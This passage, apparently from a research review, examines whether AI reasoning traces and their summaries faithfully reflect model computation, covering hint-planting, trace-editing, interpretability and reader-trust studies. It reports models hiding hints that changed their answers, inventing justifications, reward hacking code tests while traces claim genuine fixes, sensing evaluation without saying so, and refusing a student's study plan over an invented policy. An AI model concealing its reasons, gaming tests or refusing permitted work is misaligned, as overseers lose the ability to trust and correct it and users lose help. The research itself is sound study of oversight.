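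Replacement tests also favour summaries that simply state the answer. For two of the models, the last line of the trace alone scored within 2 points of the full trace on both sets of questions, and removing that line lowered the score by 2.9 to 8.5 points. When Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, between 39.9% and 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though the models still had all the evidence. By this standard, "The drone should land" would score well as a summary of the monitor's reasoning, although it gives none of the reasons for landing. A replacement test on explanations should therefore leave out the conclusion.

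The result also depends on how the model receives the text. Li and colleagues edited a passage so that it supported a different answer, had a model write a trace from the edited version, and then restored the original, so that the trace and the evidence disagreed. When gpt-oss-20b continued from the trace as if it were its own thinking, it followed the restored evidence on HotpotQA only 24.0% of the time. When a new request supplied the same trace as ordinary text, followed by the evidence, it did so 78.0% of the time. When the trace and evidence agreed, removing the trace lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both arrangements. A replacement test could therefore give a summary the same score in two systems, even though one of them would keep repeating the summary's conclusion after the facts had changed. Much of the difference may come from the order of the inputs, which explained most of the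 gap for two of the three models.

### Reasoning summaries in commercial products

The largest language model providers don't show customers the full reasoning trace. At most, users see a short reasoning summary instead. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, explains that one model answers the request and another writes the summary. The answering model never receives the summary, and no setting returns the raw reasoning. On Anthropic's newest models, developers get a summary only if they ask for one, but they pay for all the hidden reasoning either way.

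According to the guide, the summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. Its example asks for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, and the summary contains these lines:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A developer can check the arithmetic and confirm that the answer is 21. But the lines would be just as correct if the model had first tried another method, made a mistake or recalled the answer. The developer can split the summary into claims and test whether they suffice, but can't match them to the trace or look for omissions. A pilot without access to the monitor's log would be in the same position, and would have no reason to reject "the battery was hot in flight".

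Google describes the "thought summaries" for its Gemini models as summarised versions of the raw thoughts, and returns only the summaries. It still advises developers who get an unexpected answer to study the summary to see how Gemini broke down the task and reached its conclusion. This advice is reasonable if the summary is faithful to the raw thoughts and the raw thoughts are faithful to the model's computation, but developers can't check either condition.

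Providers' reasons for hiding the trace affect what a summary may contain. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* warns that raw reasoning might include harmful content or reveal instructions that a developer meant to keep private. OpenAI has also cited "competitive advantage", which the developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean that it didn't want other companies training models on its reasoning. Willison objected that developers need to see how a model handled their prompts.

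A summariser therefore has to deliberately leave out some things, which can include things the reader needs. If a hidden instruction caused a model to refuse a request, a summary that keeps the instruction hidden can't give the real reason for the refusal. Claude's summaries also sometimes stop partway, which Anthropic tells users of its app happens when the reasoning involves information that its safety systems flag as risky, but the app then displays a message so the reader knows that something is missing.

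In its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported testing its summaries for safety. It trained the summariser to avoid prohibited content, then found that 0.06% of responses had such content in the summary but not in the answer. It found no summaries that improperly reproduced training data. Neither test would detect a harmless but invented step, or the omission of an important one.

More recent testing has focused on the full trace. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes experiments in which another model reads the reasoning and tries to detect misbehaviour. Monitors that could read the reasoning were substantially more informative than monitors that could see only actions and final outputs. The card reports no equivalent test for the summaries that users see, so these results don't show how much users can learn from a summary.

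The summariser can also change while the reasoning model stays the same. *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude 4 models on its AWS cloud service, warns that the summariser's instructions may change. A user who notices that the summaries no longer mention doubts can't tell whether the model has become more confident or the summariser has new instructions.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, compared displayed summaries with hidden reasoning and found the reasoning more detailed. Any summary is less detailed than its source, so this finding doesn't settle whether the omissions mislead readers.

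### What the answer leaves out

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, allow a fuller comparison because their traces are public. Developers who use them also have to choose how much of the reasoning to show users. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) advises against showing users the models' reasoning without filtering, moderating or summarising it. If a developer shows only the answer, users get no explanation beyond what the answer contains.

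In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the thinking text of 12 open-weight models with their answer text. The models received 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a claim that a professor favoured a certain option or that somebody had obtained the answer key without permission. For the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested, Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint.

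| Thinking text mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of all these cases, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. When the thinking text mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time. The first rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and it also depended on the hint. The models' output often mentioned following a professor, but less often mentioned using a stolen answer key or sticking to an earlier answer.

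Young read more than 60 cases and found three ways the hint disappeared. In most cases from the models with the highest rates, the answer was a single letter with no explanation. For example, on an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct but switched to C to match the supposed answer key, and the user saw only "C".

Sometimes the answer referred to the hint vaguely. In one case, the hint was presented as coming from an answer key accessed without authorisation, but the answer attributed the choice to "the given information".

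The remaining cases are the most misleading. In one, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose between statements about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. Its thinking text supported option B, but it followed the hint and answered D. The answer then gave an argument that appeared nowhere in the thinking text, that diabetes makes urine more dilute and so reduces the mineral deposits on a catheter.

A claim-by-claim check would catch the argument about dilute urine because it has no match in the recorded reasoning. But the check would find nothing to match in an answer of "C", and it would accept "the given information", which does have a source in the prompt. Only a search for omissions would reveal the problems in those two cases. A monitor that checks only for invented claims would therefore miss omissions, which seem to be the most common kind of divergence.

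The 55.4% figure counts answers that give only a letter the same as answers that give a false reason, although giving no reason is less deceptive. Long thinking texts also have more chances to include one of Young's keywords, some of which are ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern". The search would count a model that merely repeated the prompt as mentioning the hint, but it misses paraphrases in both texts. Some answers were cut off at the model's length limit, which Young estimates could have raised the rate by up to about 3 points.

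The 55.4% rate also applies only to questions where a misleading hint succeeded. OpenAI's o1 card reports a much lower rate for more ordinary requests. A monitor read the reasoning and output for about 100,000 artificial prompts and flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. About half of those involved an invented policy. In one, a student asked for a study plan for a university application, and the model decided that writing it would be a form of cheating but gave the student only an apology and a refusal. The two studies used different models and looked for different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but 55.4% clearly isn't an estimate of how often answers conceal something in everyday use.

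A checker also needs the thinking text to find out where a fault arose. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which examines summaries that language models write, classifies a model's reasoning separately from the summary that follows. One of its categories is for reasoning that complies with the task but leads to a summary that doesn't. The paper also notes that two models can write identical unfaithful summaries after quite different reasoning. Someone who saw only the summaries couldn't tell whether to correct the reasoning or the writing.

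Even a complete comparison of the two texts can miss a hint's influence. In 11.8% of Young's cases, the model chose the hinted answer but neither text contained a keyword. In some of these cases, the model may have mentioned the hint in other words or reached the same answer by chance. In others, the hint may have changed the answer without being mentioned in either text.

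## Testing whether written reasoning reflects the computation

A reasoning trace can leave out what produced the answer. Suppose a language model receives the drone's readings along with a note that the chief engineer wants the drone to keep flying. The model writes that the balance score is only slightly low, that the vibration sensor may be noisy, and that the drone can keep flying. If the model recommends landing whenever the note is absent, then the note was the main reason for the advice, and the pilot wouldn't learn this even from an exact summary of the written reasoning.

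To detect such an omission, researchers change something in the prompt or the trace and measure what happens to the answer.

### Planting a hint

The hint test changes the prompt:

1. Ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

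Even if the trace describes the hint's influence, the rest of it could be unfaithful, and the model might not report an influence that nobody planted. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, it probably leaves out something that changed the answer.

Recent tests follow the pattern of *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which used six kinds of hint with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that study acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Training that rewarded correct answers improved these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

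Young ran a similar test on the 12 open-weight models from the previous section. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, not counting a hint that only reordered the options. Young scored the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other accepted any trace with a matching phrase, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

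| Hint | Cases | Claude judge | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

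Conclusions about how often models acknowledge hints can reverse depending on whether phrase matching or a Claude judge does the scoring. Professor hints have the highest acknowledgement rate with phrase matching and the second-lowest with the judge, probably because a model can mention the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for its answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with phrase matching (98.9%) but seventh with the judge (68.3%).

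Under the Claude judge, rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model could explain the gap. A single percentage therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know which hints and which judge were used.

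Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose an uncertain model would switch to the hinted option on 5% of questions after any small change to the prompt. If it switches on 20% of questions when the hint is present, a quarter of those switches might be due to chance. The test would count those traces as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

More recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models still switch to hinted answers, but outside testers see only summaries of their reasoning. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, the summariser could have left it out. Results for these models are therefore not directly comparable with results for models whose full traces are public.

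Models also seem to acknowledge harmful hints more often than helpful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In a multiple-choice test, part of such a gap could be an artefact. A correct hint can cause a switch only if the model first answered wrongly, and the model may get the question right on the second attempt without relying on the hint.

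### Cases without a planted hint

According to Young, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) that written reasoning is frequently unfaithful in natural settings, as well as in experiments with planted hints. They distinguish this broader problem from a failure to mention such hints.

Without a planted hint, researchers don't know in advance which influence to look for, but they can look for contradictory answers. For example, they could ask a model in one conversation whether drone A vibrates more than drone B, and in another whether B vibrates more than A. If the model answers yes both times, with a plausible argument each time, at least one argument is wrong. One contradictory pair could be an ordinary mistake. If the model leaned towards yes over hundreds of pairs, it would probably be justifying answers that came from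 a habit of saying yes, which it never mentions in its arguments.

### Inserting a false step

Researchers can edit the trace instead of the prompt and check whether the model's later reasoning changes. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false steps into traces about multiple-choice questions. Some steps restated the options with the letters shifted, so that A became B and B became C. Others added a mistake to the option the model had chosen.

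The researchers then let the model continue. If it pointed out the error, its conclusion should stay the same. If it accepted the shifted letters, its conclusion should shift by one letter, and if it accepted the spoiled option, it should choose a different one. A model fails if, for example, it adopts the new letters but still concludes with the old letter. The table gives the percentage of traces that passed on GPQA. Each false step was either an ordinary next step or a backtracking step, in which the model appears to reconsider. R1-7B and R1-32B are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

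| Model | Shifted letters, ordinary | Shifted letters, backtracking | Spoiled option, ordinary | Spoiled option, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 28.8 | 39.5 | 53.7 | 60.1 |
| R1-32B | 46.4 | 62.9 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 40.4 | 68.8 | 54.3 | 68.9 |

Models responded more consistently to backtracking steps than to ordinary ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that backtracking steps prompt a model to re-evaluate its reasoning, while it may continue as before after an ordinary step. So a trace can contain a plain statement that doesn't affect its conclusion.

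Both passes and failures can be misleading. A model passes if it corrects the error and keeps its conclusion, but it would also keep its conclusion if it had settled on an answer before writing the trace. A failure may come from the edit itself, since the blackmail experiments showed that models often ignore handwritten text they would not have produced. The test is most informative when a model accepts the false step and changes its conclusion to match, because this is hard to explain unless the step had an effect.

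### Checking that the answer follows from the trace

A model could also reason consistently within its trace and then answer on some other basis. To test this, Xiong and colleagues replaced the trace's conclusion with a different one. In some traces they only asserted the new conclusion, and in others they added a plausible argument for it. They measured two things:

- **Consistency:** whether the model's final answer matches the altered conclusion.
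- **Reliance:** whether the model gives the same final answer when it has to answer immediately as when it can first write an explanation.

One altered trace, about a statistic for Tunisia, failed both tests. It ended with option B, 39%. QwQ-32B answered B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could write an explanation first, it cited a survey, rejected 39% and answered A.

The table gives average results as percentages.

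| Model and questions | Reliance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| R1-32B, GPQA | 67.1 | 40.8 |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 83.8 | 19.5 |
| R1-32B, MMLU facts | 94.5 | 81.8 |
| QwQ-32B, MMLU facts | 85.6 | 13.4 |

QwQ-32B has the highest reliance score of the six models on GPQA and the lowest consistency score. These results are compatible because the reliance score only compares two answers with each other. A model that did not use the trace either time could give the same answer twice and get a perfect reliance score. A high score therefore shows that the explanation made little difference to the answer, but not that the answer came from the trace.

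Low consistency can also have more than one explanation. If a trace contains a careful argument that the drone is out of balance and a researcher changes only the last line to "keep flying", a model that answers "land" may have followed the argument better than one that follows the last line. On GPQA, when R1-32B could explain itself before answering, its answer matched the new conclusion much more often with a supporting argument (42.8%) than without one (17.4%). QwQ-32B's answer usually didn't match the new conclusion in either case (21.5% and 17.3%). It may have relied on earlier steps in the trace or worked the question out again, and the test can't distinguish between these.

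### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have read too much into the hint test. A language model's computation is spread over many internal components, and compressing it into a sequence of sentences will leave out some influences. A trace that omits a hint may therefore be an incomplete account of real reasoning rather than a false one. They conclude that the omission doesn't prove a trace is unfaithful, but they don't claim that every trace is faithful.

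The hint test flagged at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful in every combination of three small models, three question sets and three kinds of hint. The flagged traces were then given two other tests.

One test replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace counts as faithful because the answer depended on it. In many settings, more than 20% of the flagged traces passed, and 60% passed for Llama 3.2 3B when black squares marked the hinted option. In a follow-up with two larger models, up to 72% passed with the same kind of hint.

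The other test trains the model further so that it forgets one step of the trace, then has it answer without writing any reasoning. If forgetting any one of the steps changes the answer, the trace counts as faithful. For every question set and hint, at least half of the Llama 3.2 3B traces suitable for this test passed.

These results show that the tests measure different things, but they don't show that the flagged traces reflect the computation. If the chief engineer's note led the drone model to write a one-sided argument, and the model then relied on that argument, deleting it could change the answer. The trace would pass even though the pilot still knew nothing about the note. The forgetting test is even further from measuring what a reader wants to know. It applies only when a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so in these cases the model could reach the hinted answer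 without writing anything. If erasing a step changes the answer, the model had stored something relevant, but it may not have used the written sentence. A long trace also has more chances to pass, since one successful step is enough.

Zaman and Srivastava also tried sampling more responses. If a model omits a hint only because it has to be selective, they argue, further attempts should sometimes include it. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer. If c of those acknowledge the hint, the chance that at least one of k responses chosen at random acknowledges it is

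1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, this chance reached about 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, though it stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With the other hints, it hardly rose for any of the three.

The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If 10 out of 100 responses mention the chief engineer's note, the chance of finding a mention is 10% when one of those responses is drawn and 84% when 16 are, even though 90% omit the note. The formula gives a rising curve whenever some responses mention the hint and some don't, and a nearly flat one when mentions are extremely rare. The difference between hints could therefore reflect only how often models mention each one. The experiment also gave models more attempts without allowing longer traces, so it doesn't directly test whether length limits cause the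 omissions. It does show that a model can sometimes state an influence that it usually omits.

The judge in this study's hint test was also weak. Only 36% of the traces it marked as acknowledging the hint really did, and it found only 31% of the traces that acknowledged it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the deletion and forgetting tests on traces without any of the hint's words, and their findings didn't change.

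### Separating the hint's two routes

Their best evidence comes from measuring how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. They combined prompts and traces from different runs and recorded the probability of the hinted answer. The drone example could give these results:

| Prompt | Trace | Probability of "keep flying" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 0.10 |
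| With the note | Written without the note | 0.40 |
| Without the note | Written with the note | 0.30 |

Changing only the prompt gives the note's direct effect, 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Changing only the trace gives its indirect effect, 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. These effects may not add up to the total effect, because the prompt and trace can interact.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had an indirect effect, through the trace, for all three small models on all three question sets, even though none of the traces they analysed acknowledged the hint. The direct effect was larger on two question sets for Gemma 3 4B, while the indirect effect was larger on two for Llama 3 8B. Metadata hints, which state the answer outright, generally worked more directly, and black squares worked more through the trace.

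This is good evidence that an unacknowledged hint can act through the reasoning a model writes, but it doesn't show that the trace describes that influence accurately. A rationalisation can have an indirect effect too, because an argument written to support "keep flying" tends to make that answer more likely once it is in the model's context.

### When the omitted hint decided the answer

A defender of the hint test can reply that it doesn't penalise trivial omissions, because it keeps only the cases in which the hint appears to have changed the answer. A pilot needs to know that the model's advice would have been different without the chief engineer's note, even if they don't need a list of every influence on the model.

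This argument is convincing about what readers need, but whether it holds for the computation depends on how much the hint contributed. Suppose the model always gives its more probable answer, and the note lowers the probability of "land" from 51% to 49%. The advice changes, but the model relied almost entirely on the readings both times, so a trace that discusses only the readings is a fair account of most of the computation. If the note lowers the probability from 95% to 5%, the same trace is badly misleading. The hint test gives the same result in both cases because, like the removal measure for premises, it shows whether a factor changed the answer but not how much support the factor gave. Reporting the change in probability for each omission would help distinguish such cases.

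It also matters whether a hint affects the answer through the trace or directly. When a metadata hint acts mainly on the answer directly, it is hard to call the trace merely incomplete, because its argument did little to produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava themselves think such hints encourage rationalisation after the fact. They have a better case for calling the trace incomplete when the hint is a black square, because much of the hint's influence then seems to pass through the trace. But the trace still doesn't warn the reader that the model might not have written the same argument without the squares.

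Part of the dispute is about how to define faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* makes completeness a condition of it, while Zaman and Srivastava treat the two as separate. A trace that omits a decisive hint is not faithful to the computation, even if the steps it reports were real, because it leaves out what produced the answer. The distinction still helps a designer, because adding a sentence about the hint can repair an incomplete trace but not an argument that played no part in the answer.

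### Training a model to rely on its trace

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* also proposes measures that don't need a planted hint. One blocks the model from using the prompt directly when it answers, so that it has only the trace. If the probabilities of its answers barely change, the trace contains most of what mattered. Another blocks the trace instead, and if the probabilities barely change, the model didn't need the trace. A third calculates how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the prompt and in the trace.

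The researchers checked these measures on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Language models classified 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces and 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's as acknowledging the hint. The sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the measure based on blocking the trace ranked it as less faithful. The researchers concluded that the blocking measure is unreliable on its own. That conclusion follows only if acknowledging a hint is the right standard, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

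They then changed how models learn. During ordinary reinforcement learning, a model can learn to go straight from the prompt to the answer without using its reasoning trace. In the method that worked most consistently, only the words in the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.

One experiment trained models to repair faulty computer code. The models could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs for the visible tests. Under every training method, they eventually passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, their traces almost never revealed the cheating and often described a genuine repair instead. After training with the new method, the models still cheated, but their traces revealed it much more often.

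In another experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only during testing. The model followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training, but its traces showed more signs of this. These models are small, and a trace that mentions a hint doesn't necessarily show how the model used it. A separate arithmetic experiment gives better evidence than counting mentions. The researchers altered the hint in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects. After ordinary training, altering the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. After most of the new methods, altering the trace had at least roughly as much effect as altering the prompt.

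### Looking inside the model

If researchers could identify the internal cause of an answer, they could check whether the written reasoning mentions it. One approach is to look for circuits, groups of internal components that together carry out part of a computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 129 questions with two possible answers to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

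They traced this to an interaction between internal signals for harm and refusal, which made the model attend less to the correct option. Suppressing one refusal signal brought accuracy back to 93%. This is stronger causal evidence than a hint test, because the researchers changed the suspected cause inside the model. But they present the work as preliminary, and the experiment measured only which option the model chose. To test the model's written reasoning, they would also have to ask it to explain its choice and check whether the explanation mentioned the harmful intent.

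Another approach translates a model's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't write this down.

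Such a description can reveal something missing from the trace, but it may itself be unfaithful. Training rewards descriptions for helping the second model reconstruct the activations, not directly for being faithful. A description could help with the reconstruction and still mislead a person, as could a summary that can replace a trace. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

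According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic now puts more effort into tools that translate a model's internal activity into text because this approach is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can alert an investigator to a possible omission in a model's written reasoning, but they can't confirm that the reasoning reflects the computation.

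The need for internal evidence also grows as models do more reasoning without writing it down. *Measuring AI Reasoning* gives a theoretical reason to expect written steps to matter on some hard problems. A standard language model runs a fixed number of layers of computation for each word it produces, so it can't fit a search of unlimited length into one pass. But it can write down partial results and continue from them. On a problem that needs such a search, the model must do part of the computation through its written steps, although their ordinary meaning may not match how the model uses them.

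This argument doesn't cover problems that a model can solve in a single pass, and newer models may solve more problems this way. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### The missing ground truth

When two of these tests disagree about a trace, researchers have no known correct answer to check them against. They can inspect the numbers inside an open model, but they have no agreed method for turning all of them into a list of reasons. Human judges can tell whether a trace mentions a hint, but not whether the rest of it matches the computation. Even when two tests agree, both could be making the same mistake.

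Puzzles with a known solution path can help test whether a model uses the relevant information. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) uses questions about which points in a graph are reachable from others. A search algorithm verifies that a small edit to the graph changes the required path and therefore the correct answer. If the model's answer doesn't change, the model isn't using the information it should. A correct change shows that the model used relevant information, but it may not have followed the required path. The study tests models that reason in internal states instead of text, though researchers could use similar puzzles to examine written reasoning.

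Researchers could check these tests more fully on models built to reason in a known way. An engineer could construct one small network that issues the drone's warning only through R1 and R2, and another that issues it only through R3. When v, b, h and f are all true, both networks would recommend landing. The explanation "high vibration and a low balance score meant imbalance, so the drone should land" would be faithful only for the first network. With many such pairs, researchers could count how often each test passed an unfaithful explanation or failed a faithful one.

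The same networks could help with the dispute about incompleteness. Zaman and Srivastava note that a trace might omit a hint because it compresses the only route the model used, or because the model used several routes and the trace describes one that didn't involve the hint. They say that to tell these cases apart, researchers would need settings in which they know which routes are active and what information the model uses. An engineer could build one network with a single route and another with two, then check whether repeated sampling gives different results for each.

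A language model deliberately trained to misbehave is a less complete substitute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to test auditing tools, and an auditor who finds the planted behaviour has clearly succeeded. The developers, though, know only what they trained the model to do, not which computation produced each answer. In a hand-built network that computation is known, but the network is much simpler than a commercial model. A test that performed perfectly on such networks could still fail on a large model, whose computation may not divide into routes that can be described in a sentence.

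## What explanations do to a reader's judgement

Even if an explanation shows exactly how a system reached its conclusion, a pilot still has to decide whether the conclusion is right. A faithful account of bad reasoning helps only if the pilot notices the reasoning is bad. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving people right and wrong conclusions, with and without explanations, and counting how often they judge correctly. In many studies, researchers also ask people whether they like or trust an explanation, but an explanation can raise those ratings without improving people's judgement.

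### Answers that readers cannot check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

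Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. The table gives percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | "False trust" |
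|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9 | 53 | 53.8 | 47.3 |
| Summary | 64.6 | 52 | 56.2 | 43.6 |
| Full trace | 76.0 | 55 | 60.4 | 41.9 |
| Argument for | 75.0 | 58 | 58.3 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 47 | 60.4 | 40.9 |

The rates for wrong answers follow from two other columns. Since half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The share of wrong answers accepted is therefore

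1 + (right answers accepted) − 2 × (accuracy).

For the full trace, the rate is 1 + 0.760 − 1.208 = 0.552. Palod and colleagues also publish the rate directly, and their values differ from the calculated ones by up to 1.2 percentage points. In their published figures, people who had the trace accepted slightly fewer wrong answers (54.0%) than people who had only the answer (54.2%), so the order of those two groups isn't reliable.

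Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so no group did well. The full trace and the two-sided arguments tied for the best accuracy but led to different mistakes. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people shown the trace would reject 24 right ones and accept 55 wrong ones, compared with 32 and 47 for people shown the two-sided arguments. If the answers were drone warnings, a pilot who feared a crash more than an unnecessary landing would be better off with the trace. Someone deciding whether to take a drug on a model's advice might prefer the two-sided arguments.

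Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The trace made people accept many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones, so it also helped them tell the two apart.

The paper's statement that traces increased false trust compared with the answer alone contradicts its own table. It measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest for the group that saw only the answer. The share can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, if their acceptance of right answers rises proportionally more. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept about 61 right and 53 wrong, so 46% of the accepted answers would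 be wrong. With the trace, they would accept about 76 right and 55 wrong, which lowers the share to 42%.

The study is also too small to rank the five formats. Each group made about 200 judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for the 6.6-point gain in accuracy from the trace would run from about −3 to +16 points. One person's judgements are probably related, which would make the interval wider. The results section reports no significance tests. A study would need almost 900 independent judgements per group, or about 110 people with eight problems each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size. The clearest difference is that people accepted more right answers when they had the trace, but with five groups and several measures, that difference could be due to chance.

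### Arguments for and against

The two-sided format is still promising because it gives readers reasons to reject an answer, which a summary of one model's argument for its conclusion rarely does. But DeepSeek-V3 was told to object to every answer, right or wrong, so the reader learns nothing from the presence of an objection and only its quality can help.

In one example, R1 correctly evaluated an integral by using a symmetry. The objections were that somebody might misapply the symmetry, forget a factor of ½ or make a sign error in a later step, but none identified a mistake in the answer. If objections to wrong answers were more specific, readers could learn to tell them from objections to right answers, but Palod and colleagues didn't measure this. In the drone example, "sensors can be faulty" would apply to every warning, while "the vibration reading doubled just after a technician replaced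 the sensor" would give the pilot something to investigate.

This format doesn't describe how R1 reached its answer either, because V3 received only the problem and the answer, not the trace. So an explanation may help somebody judge a conclusion without being faithful to the trace. A designer who offers both kinds of text should label them separately, so a pilot doesn't mistake an objection for a doubt the system considered.

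### Readers who can check for themselves

An explanation adds less when readers can check the conclusion without it. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80.0% of the time when shown the answer alone and 63.6% when shown the trace. For people who said they couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. These subgroups are smaller still, so the figures are only suggestive.

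*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from justifications among more capable readers. In the study, 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance with about 150 judgements of each kind. Three language models judged the same answers without being allowed to reason first, and their accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they received the justifications.

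Zhu and colleagues propose a measure of how well justifications help readers in both situations. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a judge assesses it correctly without the justification. They then give the judge the justification, find the share of correct judgements in each group, and average the four shares. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer judges 90% of them correctly but scores only 0.5 on this measure, the same as a reader who guesses.

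Zhu and colleagues used language models as judges to apply the measure on a larger scale, and found that more accurate models often produced justifications that were less useful for catching errors. They also tested an 8-billion-parameter model at several stages of its training. On wrong answers that had fooled the judges when shown alone, the judges' score with justifications fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after the model was trained on people's preferences between responses. They suggest that this training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Rewording the justifications didn't help, but adding outside information did, such as pointing out inconsistencies with the model's other attempts at the same problem. The human study was much smaller than these tests, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to people.

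Access to evidence may also protect readers from misleading explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase over-reliance on the model compared with no explanation. Participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. In the drone example, a link from the explanation to the raw vibration readings might help a pilot more than another sentence about the readings.

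### More trust without better performance

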